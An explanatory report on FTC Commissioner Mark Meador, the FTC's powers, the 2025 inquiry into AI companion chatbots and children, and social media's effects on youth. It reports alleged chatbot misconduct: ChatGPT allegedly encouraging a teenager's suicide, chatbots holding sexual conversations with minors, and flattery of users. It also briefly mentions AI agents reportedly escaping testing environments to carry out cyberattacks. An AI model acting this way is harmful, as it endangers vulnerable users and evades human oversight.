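# FTC Commissioner Mark Meador on AI companion chatbots, children and Big Tech

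## Who Mark Meador is and what the FTC can do

Mark Meador is an American antitrust lawyer and a Republican member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. Since taking office on 16 April 2025, he has concentrated on AI companion chatbots (generative AI products that simulate a friend, confidant or partner in conversation), social media's effects on children, and the market power of the largest technology companies. Congress designed the FTC for five members, but it has had only two or three for nearly all of Meador's time there, so his vote counts for more than a commissioner's usually would.

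### Career

Meador studied philosophy at the University of Chicago and law at the University of Houston. The first job listed in his FTC biography is in the agency's Bureau of Competition, which handles antitrust. He worked in its Health Care Division, according to BCLP's *Mark Meador’s Confirmation Unlikely to Lead to Major Changes at the FTC* (2025). During the first Trump administration he was a trial attorney in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which shares civil antitrust enforcement with the FTC. He then worked for Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, as deputy chief counsel for antitrust and competition policy. Just before joining the commission, he was in private practice and was a visiting fellow at the technology policy center of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

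Meador worked almost entirely on antitrust before he became a commissioner. He told the annual conference of the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, that he had had little exposure to consumer protection until then. He said antitrust cases often depend on fine points of market definition and predictions about future harm, while he described many of the consumer protection cases as fighting evil and said the conduct in them had morally shocked him. He also quoted Leviticus on dishonest weights and measures, according to GALA's *FTC Commissioner Mark Meador Highlights Consumer Protection Priorities at NAD Con*.

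President Trump nominated Meador on 20 January 2025 for a term that runs to 25 September 2031. The Senate Commerce Committee backed him by 24 votes to 4 in early March, but the full Senate split on party lines, 50 to 46, on 10 April, as Akin's *Meador Confirmed as FTC Commissioner* (2025) reports. Between the two votes, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had supported Meador in committee because he favored strong antitrust enforcement. In *Confirmation of Mark Meador*, Klobuchar (2025) said that she respected his qualifications but would not vote to confirm anyone to the FTC until the two Democrats were reinstated. The narrow final margin is therefore a poor measure of what senators thought of Meador himself.

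### The agency's legal tools

The FTC enforces or administers more than 80 laws, according to its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 (FTC, 2026). The most important is Section 5 of the FTC Act. It bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which is the basis of the agency's consumer protection work, and separately bans "unfair methods of competition", which falls under antitrust.

A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

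Unfairness has a different test, which Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A company that falsely advertises an app as safe for children can face a deception claim. If it has made no safety promises, the FTC will more often have to argue unfairness, which is harder because it must prove the injury and weigh it against the product's benefits. In a case about a child's state of mind, the FTC must also contend with its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, under which emotional harm is not ordinarily enough, although an unwarranted risk to health or safety can be.

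The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek civil penalties when a company breaks a specific rule, certain statutes or an earlier FTC order. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its usual route into federal court to win refunds for consumers.

The ban on unfair methods of competition overlaps with the older antitrust statutes, the Sherman Act and the Clayton Act, but it reaches further. When the FTC challenges conduct that those two statutes may not cover, lawyers call it a "standalone" Section 5 case. People have long disagreed about how far this extra reach goes. Dagen's *The Curtain Rises Again on FTC Act Section 5* notes that many people have endorsed it as a way to fill gaps in the Sherman Act, while others call it vague and unbounded. The commission did not issue formal guidance on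 the subject until 2015, when it published a very brief statement of principles. It replaced that statement with a much broader one in 2022.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a merger above a certain size to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days, before closing the deal. The agencies can demand more documents, which extends the wait, and can sue to block the deal.

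Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to answer detailed questions about their business without alleging that they broke the law. The commission can publish what it learns, but a 6(b) study cannot by itself result in a penalty or an order to change a product. The FTC used this power in September 2025 to study companion chatbots.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites and apps that are aimed at children under 13, or that know they have such users, to get a parent's consent before collecting those children's personal information. Violating the COPPA rule can bring civil penalties. The law governs data, not what a product tells a child, and it does not protect anyone 13 or older. A newer statute, the Take It Down Act, requires platforms to remove certain nonconsensual sexual content within 48 hours of a victim's request. The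 FTC (2026) told the Senate that platforms had to comply from 19 May 2026.

### One commissioner's power

A commissioner acting alone can vote, publish a statement explaining the vote, give speeches and testify to Congress. By the autumn of 2026 the FTC listed 43 such items under Meador's name, including talks on farmers' right to repair their equipment and on the role of economics in antitrust trials, and several joint statements with the chairman, Andrew Ferguson. None of these binds a company. The commission can sue, accept a settlement, adopt a rule or launch a 6(b) study only if a majority of the members taking part vote for it.

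The chairman has more power than the other commissioners because he directs the staff. When Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, one of the Democrats Trump fired, briefly returned to work in September 2025, she learned that a new rule barred staff from communicating directly with any commissioner except the chairman. According to Slaughter's *Keynote Remarks* (2026), FTC staff had until then treated all five commissioners as their principals and given each the same documents and advice. If the rule still stands, it also limits what Meador can find out without Ferguson's help.

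The commission normally has three members from the president's party and two from the other. In March 2025 Trump removed both Democrats, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. That left Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, and Meador joined them in April. Holyoak left late in 2025 to become the top federal prosecutor in Utah, and since then the FTC has had two members, both Republicans. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*, reports that Democrats pressed Ferguson and Meador on their independence from Trump at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in April 2026. The latest public evidence, from September and October, suggests that the membership had not changed. Meador was giving speeches as a commissioner, and Palomarez (2026), in *Trump FTC Disappoints with Khan-tinued Biz Reg*, attacked a proposal by "FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson".

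The FTC has only two members and both must agree for it to act, so Meador can block anything Ferguson proposes. The exception is a case from which one of them recuses himself. Meador recused himself from the settlements in the FTC's litigation over insulin prices, which left the decision to Ferguson, who had first recused himself and then reversed course. Slaughter complains that neither man has explained his choice. The two rarely disagree openly. Slaughter believed that late July 2026 was the first time they had split on a matter and published statements about it.

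### Trump v. Slaughter

Since 1914 the FTC Act had allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump cited none of these. He told Slaughter that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

Slaughter and Bedoya sued. Bedoya then resigned, and the district court dismissed his claims as moot but held that Slaughter was entitled to her post. The appeals court declined to suspend that order (Mayer Brown, 2026), so she went back to work. She had to leave again within weeks, when the Supreme Court let the firing stand until it could hear the case.

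On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and that the president, who holds that power under the Constitution, must therefore control the agency (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). The majority struck down the limit on removing commissioners and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision in which the Court sided with an FTC commissioner whom Franklin Roosevelt had tried to fire. The ruling kept the Federal Reserve independent, according to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*.

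The ruling applies to Republicans as well as Democrats. Meador's term has almost five years left, but Trump or a successor can now fire him at any time and for any reason. He can therefore block Ferguson only if he is willing to risk being fired.

### Meador's speech of September 2026

Meador welcomed the ruling in a speech on 14 September 2026, "The Model, Mission, and Future of the Federal Trade Commission". In his view, the Court had ended the agency's claim to independence from the president, and the FTC should embrace accountability to the White House. He had already taken this position at his confirmation hearing, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that he was honored to help carry out Trump's agenda.

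Keith (2026) reports in *FTC’s Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan* that Meador argued independence had harmed the FTC and that "independent" had become "an excuse for incompetence". In his view, the agency spent its energy defending its status when it should have been developing Section 5, and its leaders preferred cases with a clear path to victory over harder and newer ones. He also said that the FTC's competition work came to look increasingly like the Justice Department's, and that businesses and courts never got clear guidance on when a competitive practice violates Section 5.

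Meador cited Lina Khan as an example. She chaired the FTC under President Biden from 2021 to 2025, and he now holds her seat. He accused her of "subordinating its mission to her own ambitions" and of managing staff and investigations at the expense of the agency's competition work. Khan fits poorly with his wider complaint about excessive caution, because critics usually fault her for bringing risky, novel cases, and the commission adopted its broad 2022 reading of Section 5 while she was chair.

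Meador wants the FTC to bring more standalone Section 5 cases on evolving market practices and hard competition questions, so that rules emerge from decided cases. He also wants it to make more use of its power to study whole industries. He said FTC investigations and studies between 1918 and 1998 helped bring about at least 15 acts of Congress, including the Securities Act, the Robinson-Patman Act on price discrimination, the Celler-Kefauver amendments on mergers, and COPPA.

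The list is good evidence that a study can matter even when no lawsuit follows, and that applies to chatbots too. However, "helped" is a vague word, and 15 acts in 80 years is only about one every five years. The list also poses a problem for Meador's larger argument, because the FTC Act protected commissioners from removal at will throughout those 80 years. That independence did not prevent good studies, although the list doesn't prove that it produced them.

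### The case for independence

Slaughter had made the opposite case six weeks earlier, on 3 August, at a Washington conference on the FTC's future. She argued that protection from removal guarded against corruption, forced the majority to deal with opposing views, rewarded consensus, and gave the public an account of disagreements.

Slaughter's main example on corruption is Joseph Simons, the Republican who chaired the FTC in Trump's first term. The president reportedly called on him to use the agency against political speech, and he refused. After the firings of 2025, the FTC pursued Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, and lost in court on First Amendment grounds. The FTC also reached a $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon in 2025 over claims that the company trapped people in Prime subscriptions. Amazon had given money to Trump's inauguration, but Slaughter says she does not know whether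 the deal was a favor, because she was no longer there to read the confidential file and no dissenting commissioner remained to tell the public if something was wrong.

Slaughter gives more concrete evidence on consensus, from the commission's ruling against the merger of Illumina and Grail, two biotechnology companies. Khan worked to win the support of Christine Wilson, a Republican commissioner, and the appeals court later adopted much of Wilson's reasoning. Slaughter also quotes Ferguson. The week before she was fired, he said that dissents from the other party help courts, markets and the public, and that he had written more than 400 pages of them.

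Other former officials at the conference doubted that the removal clause had produced these benefits. Maureen Ohlhausen, a Republican and former acting chairman of the FTC, largely agreed about the benefits but attributed them to the agency's customs, some of which she thought had begun to break down under Biden. Bilal Sayyed, a former head of its policy planning office, noted that many executive agencies work well under leaders whom the president can fire. The American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteur's Report: The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) records both views. They weaken Slaughter's claim that removal protection was the cause, but they don't help Meador much, because his commission lacks the customs in question (commissioners from both parties and equal access to staff).

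The loss also matters for his own program, because building law through cases takes years and companies will rely on the results only if they expect the next commission to keep them. In Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, lawyers at the firm Wiley expect presidential control to make enforcement shift more when administrations change. Business groups already object to the uncertainty. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *FTCA5* (2026) argues that unclear Section 5 criteria raise compliance costs and discourage legitimate competition. It wants the FTC to name the specific practices it intends to challenge, whereas Meador would develop the rules by bringing cases.

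## The FTC's 2025 inquiry into AI companion chatbots

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador voted 3-0 to issue the orders.

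The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b), so it accused nobody of breaking the law. In its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), it gave each company 45 days to answer under oath and requested records going back to January 2022. It asked how much each chatbot earns from each age group, how many minutes a day the heaviest users spend on it, and what the company has done to make conversations longer. It also asked for the companies' safety claims, what they had told app stores to obtain an age rating, and how they decided whether to allow sexual conversations with minors. Companies had to list the safeguards they had considered and explain why they rejected any of them. The FTC promised to report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so its eventual report may not show which company did what.

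### Meador's statement

In his *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025), published with the vote, Meador begins with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 and left long logs of conversations with ChatGPT. Meador writes that the chatbot allegedly fed Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped with his plans. Nobody disputes the death or the existence of the logs. The claim that ChatGPT contributed to the death comes from a lawsuit by Adam's parents and from press coverage, and Meador writes "allegedly" each time he describes the chatbot's role. He also writes that the case is "not an outlier", since reports of chatbots amplifying suicidal thoughts have increased as the technology has become more popular. He is less careful here, because such reports would increase with popularity even if the risk to each user stayed the same.

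The parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI published a post the same day about safeguards it hoped to improve, and it has since denied that ChatGPT caused the death. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with 12 others over mental health harms attributed to ChatGPT, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports. The litigation is still at an early stage; in early August the court was approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

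Meador then cites reports in the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post that chatbots from several companies had held sexual conversations with underage users. The Journal's reporters relied on their own test conversations. Such tests show how a chatbot can respond, but not how often it responds that way to real teenagers. The FTC asked the companies for that figure, among others.

Meador's firmest evidence concerns Meta. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal guidance allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed such passages. The document does not show how many children had such conversations.

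Meador concludes from these cases that chatbots differ in kind from earlier technology. Familiar internet platforms present known risks and offer parental controls, he writes, while chatbots that endorse sexual exploitation and physical harm pose a threat "of a wholly new order". He then quotes *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's July 2025 AI strategy, on how poorly the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are understood. Their makers often cannot explain a particular output, which makes the systems hard to predict and hard to use where lives are at stake. Meador leaves out the plan's examples of such uses, defense and national security, and applies the point to a teenager's chatbot, which is a fair extension but not the passage's main concern.

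Meador's legal conclusion is much more conventional. Chatbots are "products like any other", he writes, and the companies that offer them must obey consumer protection law. If later law enforcement inquiries show violations, the commission "should not hesitate to act". He doesn't say that any company has broken the law.

### A new threat from an ordinary product

The two claims are compatible, because one describes the danger and the other describes the maker's legal duties, and old duties often cover new dangers. However, Meador's reason for calling the threat new is weak, since a company can add parental controls to a chatbot too. A better reason is that a social network mostly passes on what other people write, while a chatbot composes the message itself, so a sexual message it sends to a child comes from the company's own product. This difference supports both of his claims, because it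 makes a chatbot more like an ordinary product than a social network is.

The harder problem is that a company may be unable to predict what its chatbot will write. If so, it has little basis for an unqualified promise that the chatbot is safe. That would help the FTC in a deception case, but in an unfairness case the company could argue that it had no affordable way to prevent the harm.

### How Ferguson and Holyoak explained their votes

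Ferguson said in the announcement that protecting children online was a top priority, and so was "fostering innovation in critical sectors of our economy". He wanted the FTC to consider the effects of chatbots on children while the United States kept its lead in AI.

*Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) opens with the president's policy of American AI dominance and cites the AI Action Plan's call to innovate faster and remove unnecessary regulation. Meador cites the same plan only for its warning about poorly understood systems, and he mentions neither innovation nor competition with other countries. But Holyoak had a longer record on this subject. She had urged the commission to study companion chatbots in speeches in April and June 2025, and she was troubled by reports that employees had warned their companies about the risk to young users. All three commissioners voted for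 the same questions, and Meador's statement differs from Holyoak's mainly in its tone and in how directly he raises the prospect of enforcement.

### A worked example

A hypothetical case, which is not Meador's, helps show what treating chatbots as ordinary products would involve. Suppose a company advertises a companion app as "safe for teens" and obtains a 13+ rating from an app store, but the app's characters then hold sexual conversations with 15-year-olds.

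The FTC would probably start with deception. It would need the advertisements, the app store listing, and evidence that a reasonable parent or teenager would take "safe" to rule out sexual conversations. It would also have to show that the claim was material, which should be easy because safety affects whether a parent allows the app. It would not have to identify anyone the claim had fooled, as Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, notes. To prove the claim false, the FTC would want chat logs, internal test results and figures on how often minors receive sexual messages. It asked for most of this in its 2025 orders.

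The case could fail if the company had promised less, for example that it "works to keep teens safe", or if it had clearly warned parents about sexual content. It would also be weaker if sexual messages were very rare and appeared only after users worked hard to get around the filters. If the company had made no safety claim, the FTC would have to argue that it had misled people by leaving something out. Ferguson told the Senate in April 2026, while discussing country-of-origin labels, that such cases are harder than those about false statements.

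The deception claim has a precedent. In 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney took action against NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, partly over deceptive claims about its AI content moderation. The settlement barred the company from offering such apps to anyone under 18. All five commissioners voted for it, but The Verge reported that the two Republicans, Ferguson and Holyoak, did not think Section 5 necessarily covered every anonymous messaging app marketed to children. A case over a false promise is therefore much safer for the present FTC than one arguing that the product should not exist.

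Unfairness would not depend on the advertising, but the FTC would have to prove more:

- **Substantial injury.** Distress alone would not ordinarily be enough. The FTC would need clinical evidence, complaints or chat logs that tied the conversations to self-harm, sexual exploitation or another serious risk to health. The company would answer that a troubled teenager's problems have many causes.
- **Whether users could reasonably avoid it.** The FTC would argue that parents cannot see the conversations and that a 15-year-old cannot foresee where they will lead. This would be harder if the app had parental controls that worked, or if the teenager had lied about being an adult.
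- **Benefits.** The company would point to companionship and practice in conversation. The FTC would reply that sexual conversations with minors add nothing to those benefits, and that the right comparison is with the cost of a filter. An internal document showing that the company had tested a cheap, effective filter and rejected it because it shortened conversations would be very damaging.

Even a clear FTC win would bring limited relief, because Section 5's usual limits on fines and refunds would apply and COPPA does not cover an app's messages to a 15-year-old.

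### What the study has produced

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 15 April 2026, seven months after the FTC issued the orders, Ferguson said the study was "ongoing". He said the FTC was still receiving data and documents and would "eventually" publish a report, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). By early December 2026, there was still no sign of a report or of a case that the FTC had linked to the study. The delay is not unusual. The FTC sent 6(b) orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its staff report until September 2024.

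In the summer of 2026, the FTC opened a separate investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the risks their technology may pose to consumers. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also received one of the 2025 orders, but Anthropic did not, and the FTC has announced no connection between the two inquiries. The reported background to the new one is cyberattacks by AI agents that escaped their testing environments, rather than teenagers' use of companion chatbots.

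States have moved faster than the FTC. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over safety claims they call unfounded (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints emphasize promises to parents and cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. These cases resemble the deception half of the worked example, except that the states are suing under their own laws. Courts may rule on the deception theory before the FTC has published anything.

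Delay is also a problem because the market is changing. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a blog post about Character.AI's bankruptcy filings, Brinsa writes that a bidder has offered $10 million for assets including the app and users' chat records. If the sale goes through, Character.AI, one of the seven companies, will have handed its users' conversations to a new owner before the public learns what the FTC found.

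### Existing law or new AI rules

Five days after the orders, Meador told the National Advertising Division's conference that chatbots encouraging suicide were "novel consumer protection issues the Commission cannot ignore". In the speech, *Consumer Protection and Public Trust* (2025), he also objected to emotional attachment to chatbots itself. He said children should make friends with other children because friends, unlike bots, will tell them things they don't want to hear. He said America could protect families without losing its technological leadership, but he rejected the industry's ideal of "permissionless" innovation inside the home, where he wants parents to decide. He called people who seek access to children without permission "predators".

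Meador compared the FTC's work to product liability law, which he said rests on the same moral intuition that families should be able to trust the technology their children use. The comparison is weaker legally than morally, because people who bring product liability suits, such as the Raines, seek compensation for injuries from a defective product, while Section 5 has no general test for defects. A chatbot can be bad for a lonely teenager without being deceptive or unfair under the law.

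Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Meador at the April hearing where the FTC's authority to protect children from chatbots fell short. Meador said it was difficult to list all the gaps. He said that he and Ferguson start with the laws Congress has passed and see how far they reach, and that the study would help the FTC understand the market, identify harms and tell Congress about any gaps. This approach is reasonable, but it makes his answer depend on a study with no publication date. The day before the hearing, Marx (2026) reported in *Meador sees FTC as strong enforcer but not overly prescriptive* that Meador wanted strong enforcement of privacy law, especially for children, without telling companies how to run their businesses.

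Ferguson was more explicit, saying the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator", and he bet that Meador agreed. Meador did ask Congress to restore one power, the FTC's ability to recover money for consumers in federal court. He cited a case against Pornhub's operator over child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual content, in which he said the FTC could not obtain millions of dollars for the victims. The change would apply to every industry, but it would make a chatbot case much more worthwhile.

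Existing law protects people only if the FTC enforces it, and the agency's record on AI products is mixed. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* finds that the agency has largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do. In December 2025, the FTC also took the rare step of setting aside its own final order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant it had accused in 2024 of generating detailed fake reviews. The vote was 2-0, so Meador supported it. The FTC has still pursued companies that exaggerate what their AI can do, including Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. This pattern suggests that, in the worked example, the FTC is more likely to bring a deception case than an unfairness case.

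### The July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed applying deception law much more broadly to AI. Under the proposal, a company may deceive consumers if it steers its AI system's answers toward undisclosed ideological goals when people reasonably expect objectivity and accuracy. President Trump had ordered a policy statement on the subject in December 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's earlier AI work had largely concerned deceptive claims about what AI products could do.

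State AI laws are a central target of the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC argues that steering can be deceptive even when a company does it to comply with a law such as Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, although truthful disclosure might avoid the problem. It also contends that federal law overrides the Colorado act where the two conflict.

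The commission voted 2-0 to seek comments, and the FTC listed no separate statement by Meador. His vote is the clearest record of his position on state AI laws, but it is weak evidence because a commissioner can vote to publish a proposal without accepting all of its reasoning. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller argues on free-speech grounds that the conduct the FTC calls steering is what the Supreme Court calls editing. The Court gave video games full First Amendment protection in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* and protected platforms' choices about what content to present in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Fentonmiller also complains that the FTC identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. He points out that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined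 to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant judging the news itself.

The Fox News comparison is persuasive. If marketing a chatbot as helpful amounts to a promise of neutral answers, the FTC would have to decide which answers are neutral. The two Supreme Court cases settle less than Fentonmiller suggests, since neither concerned a chatbot, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. An FTC case about a specific, false promise of neutrality would be stronger than one about a general claim to be helpful.

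The proposal is also in some tension with the companion study. In 2025 the FTC asked companies what they were doing to restrict their chatbots' answers to minors, and in 2026 it warned them against steering answers in ways users don't expect. Most parents would expect a chatbot to refuse sexual conversations with a child, so ordinary safety filters should not count as deception. Saying so in a final statement would remove the doubt.

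### The case for narrower safeguards

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, supports limited new rules for chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) proposes letting parents mark a device as a child's. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark and block the child from that content. Ambrose also supports better parental controls and rules for conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts, but opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors and broad limits on content. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026, and Ambrose fears that differing state laws would burden companies without protecting children.

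Meador and Ambrose both want parents to decide. They disagree about chatbots that flatter and agree with their users, which Meador considers a harm and Ambrose calls a scapegoat. Ambrose's device setting would reduce adults' privacy only slightly, but it would protect only children whose parents turn it on. It would also do little about a general-purpose chatbot that teenagers are allowed to use, so the separate rule on suicidal thoughts matters more for a case like Adam Raine's.

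### Which AI risks Meador addresses

Meador's concerns about AI in these statements are suicide and self-harm, sexual conversations with minors, emotional dependence on chatbots, and sexual deepfakes. He told the Senate that AI can now produce sexual images of people who never agreed to be photographed, and he called enforcement of the Take It Down Act a high priority.

In the 2025 statement, the advertising speech and the Senate hearing, Meador does not mention catastrophic risks, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. The closest he comes is quoting a passage on unpredictable AI systems to justify studying chatbots. Ferguson has gone further. In September 2026 he warned AI companies that humans will answer for what "rogue" AI does, according to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026), published by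 the conservative outlet Townhall.

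## Social media, the tobacco comparison and age verification

In his September 2025 statement on chatbots, Meador presented social media as familiar, with known risks and parental controls to limit them. He had been much more critical on 4 June 2025, when he closed an FTC workshop on the "attention economy" by comparing social media companies to cigarette makers. He told the audience to take the companies' talk of parents and safety "with a very, very large grain of salt".

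### The speech of June 2025

Meador (2025) begins *The Attention Economy* with a list of arguments, without naming the industry they defend. The arguments are that America must support its own companies or foreign rivals will overtake them, that freedom is at stake, that parents are responsible for their own children, that the research isn't settled, and that government can't be trusted to stop once it starts. He expected the audience to think of social media, but the industry was tobacco. Meador accepts that innovation, liberty and parents' rights matter, but he objects that companies mostly use them to justify doing nothing.

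Meador then argues that both businesses depend on keeping customers addicted. Cigarette makers needed new smokers in each generation, he says, and social media companies want to hook children early because technology changes quickly. He also accuses both industries of knowing about the harm. His main evidence is internal Meta research that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, in which staff wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied at the time that the figure covered only girls who had already reported body image problems. The research also recorded what girls said about Instagram, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect, though it should have worried the company.

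Finally, Meador charges that harmful content reaches children who never looked for it. He cites evidence that more than one in four of the accounts Instagram recommended to potential predators belonged to children. He says Congress did not envision this when it passed Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers recommendations. A federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. Another appeals court had sided with Facebook on a similar question in 2019. The TikTok ruling gives Meador only limited help, because a company whose recommendations count as its own speech can argue that the First Amendment protects them.

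### The figures since 2010

Meador takes his statistics from *The Anxious Generation* (2024) by Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who blames smartphones and social media for a collapse in young people's mental health. According to these figures, since 2010 major depression has risen 145% among girls and 161% among boys, and suicide rates at ages 10 to 14 have risen 167% among girls and 91% among boys.

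Death records from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) show that the suicide rate for girls aged 10 to 14 rose from about 0.9 per 100,000 in 2010 to about 2.3 in 2021. Among the roughly 10 million US girls of that age, that is about 140 more deaths a year. The rise is real and terrible, but the annual risk to a girl of that age in 2021 was still about 1 in 43,000. Provisional CDC figures showed an 18% fall in 2022 for boys and girls of this age combined, so a percentage increase measured to a year near the 2021 peak probably overstates how far the rate was above its 2010 level when Meador spoke.

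Suicide deaths are more reliable than most of his other measures, because changes in screening and hospital coding can't explain the extra deaths. In January 2026 he added that emergency room visits for self-harm had risen by 188% among adolescent girls. The economists Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie found in New Jersey hospital records that new screening advice and coding rules explained much of the recorded rise in young people's suicide-related visits.

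### Does social media cause the harm?

Meador concedes in the June speech that it is hard to isolate social media or smartphones as single variables, but he says the link is "not all that hard to figure out". He relies mainly on timing and on how the apps work. Recent research is more divided about the link.

Nagata and colleagues, in *JAMA Network Open* (2025), followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later. Higher symptoms did not predict more use later, which counts against the idea that unhappiness leads children to spend more time online. But the associations were small, and a change in a child's life could have caused both the increased use and the symptoms.

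Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester reached a different result in the *Journal of Public Health*. They followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier social media use led to more symptoms of anxiety or depression the next year, in boys or girls.

Experiments are better at isolating a cause, but the largest one involved adults. Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid some Facebook and Instagram users to leave the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Leaving improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety very slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users.

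Haidt responds to results like these by arguing that social media harms whole groups. A teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends, which wouldn't happen if the entire class quit, so an experiment on individuals may miss most of the benefit. His argument is plausible but hard to test. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025, may provide better evidence.

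The research suggests that social media does children a small amount of harm on average, and may do some of them much more. That is enough to justify scrutiny of the apps. The research does not show that social media caused most of the rise in suicides, which is the impression Meador's speech leaves.

### Where the tobacco comparison holds and fails

The tobacco comparison is strongest on corporate conduct, and later evidence has strengthened it. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings about Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filings allege that Meta ended the work and withheld the results, and that one employee compared this to tobacco companies hiding what they knew. Meta says it stopped the work because the method was flawed.

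Some evidence also supports the word "addicted". Xiao and colleagues, in *JAMA* (2025), followed about 4,300 American children and found that those whose social media use became increasingly compulsive had two to three times the risk of suicidal behavior. Total screen time did not predict it. This suggests that feeling unable to stop matters more than the hours spent, although troubled children may also be more likely to develop compulsive habits.

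The tobacco comparison fails on the size and certainty of the harm. Smokers are 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, and no study of social media has found anything close to that for the average user. Social media companies that say the research isn't settled may be self-interested, but they are largely right, whereas tobacco companies were wrong when they said the same about smoking. Restricting social media can also limit what people read and say, while restricting cigarettes does not.

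Meador mentions Joe Camel, the cartoon character in R.J. Reynolds's cigarette advertising, but leaves out the FTC's role. In 1994 the commission voted 3-2 to drop its investigation of the campaign. It changed course in 1997 and accused the company of unfairly marketing cigarettes to children. R.J. Reynolds retired the character within weeks, and the FTC dropped the case in 1999, after a settlement with 46 states had banned cartoons in cigarette advertising. This precedent supports Meador's argument better than most of his rhetoric does, because the FTC used its unfairness authority against a campaign aimed at children, although it moved slowly.

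### The case for age verification

Meador discussed age verification as a remedy at an FTC workshop on 28 January 2026. In *Age Verification Workshop*, Meador (2026) argues that the principle behind it is old. He says shops don't sell cigarettes to 12-year-olds or bourbon to 16-year-olds, GameStop won't sell M-rated video games to preteens, and AMC cinemas turn 13-year-olds away from R-rated films.

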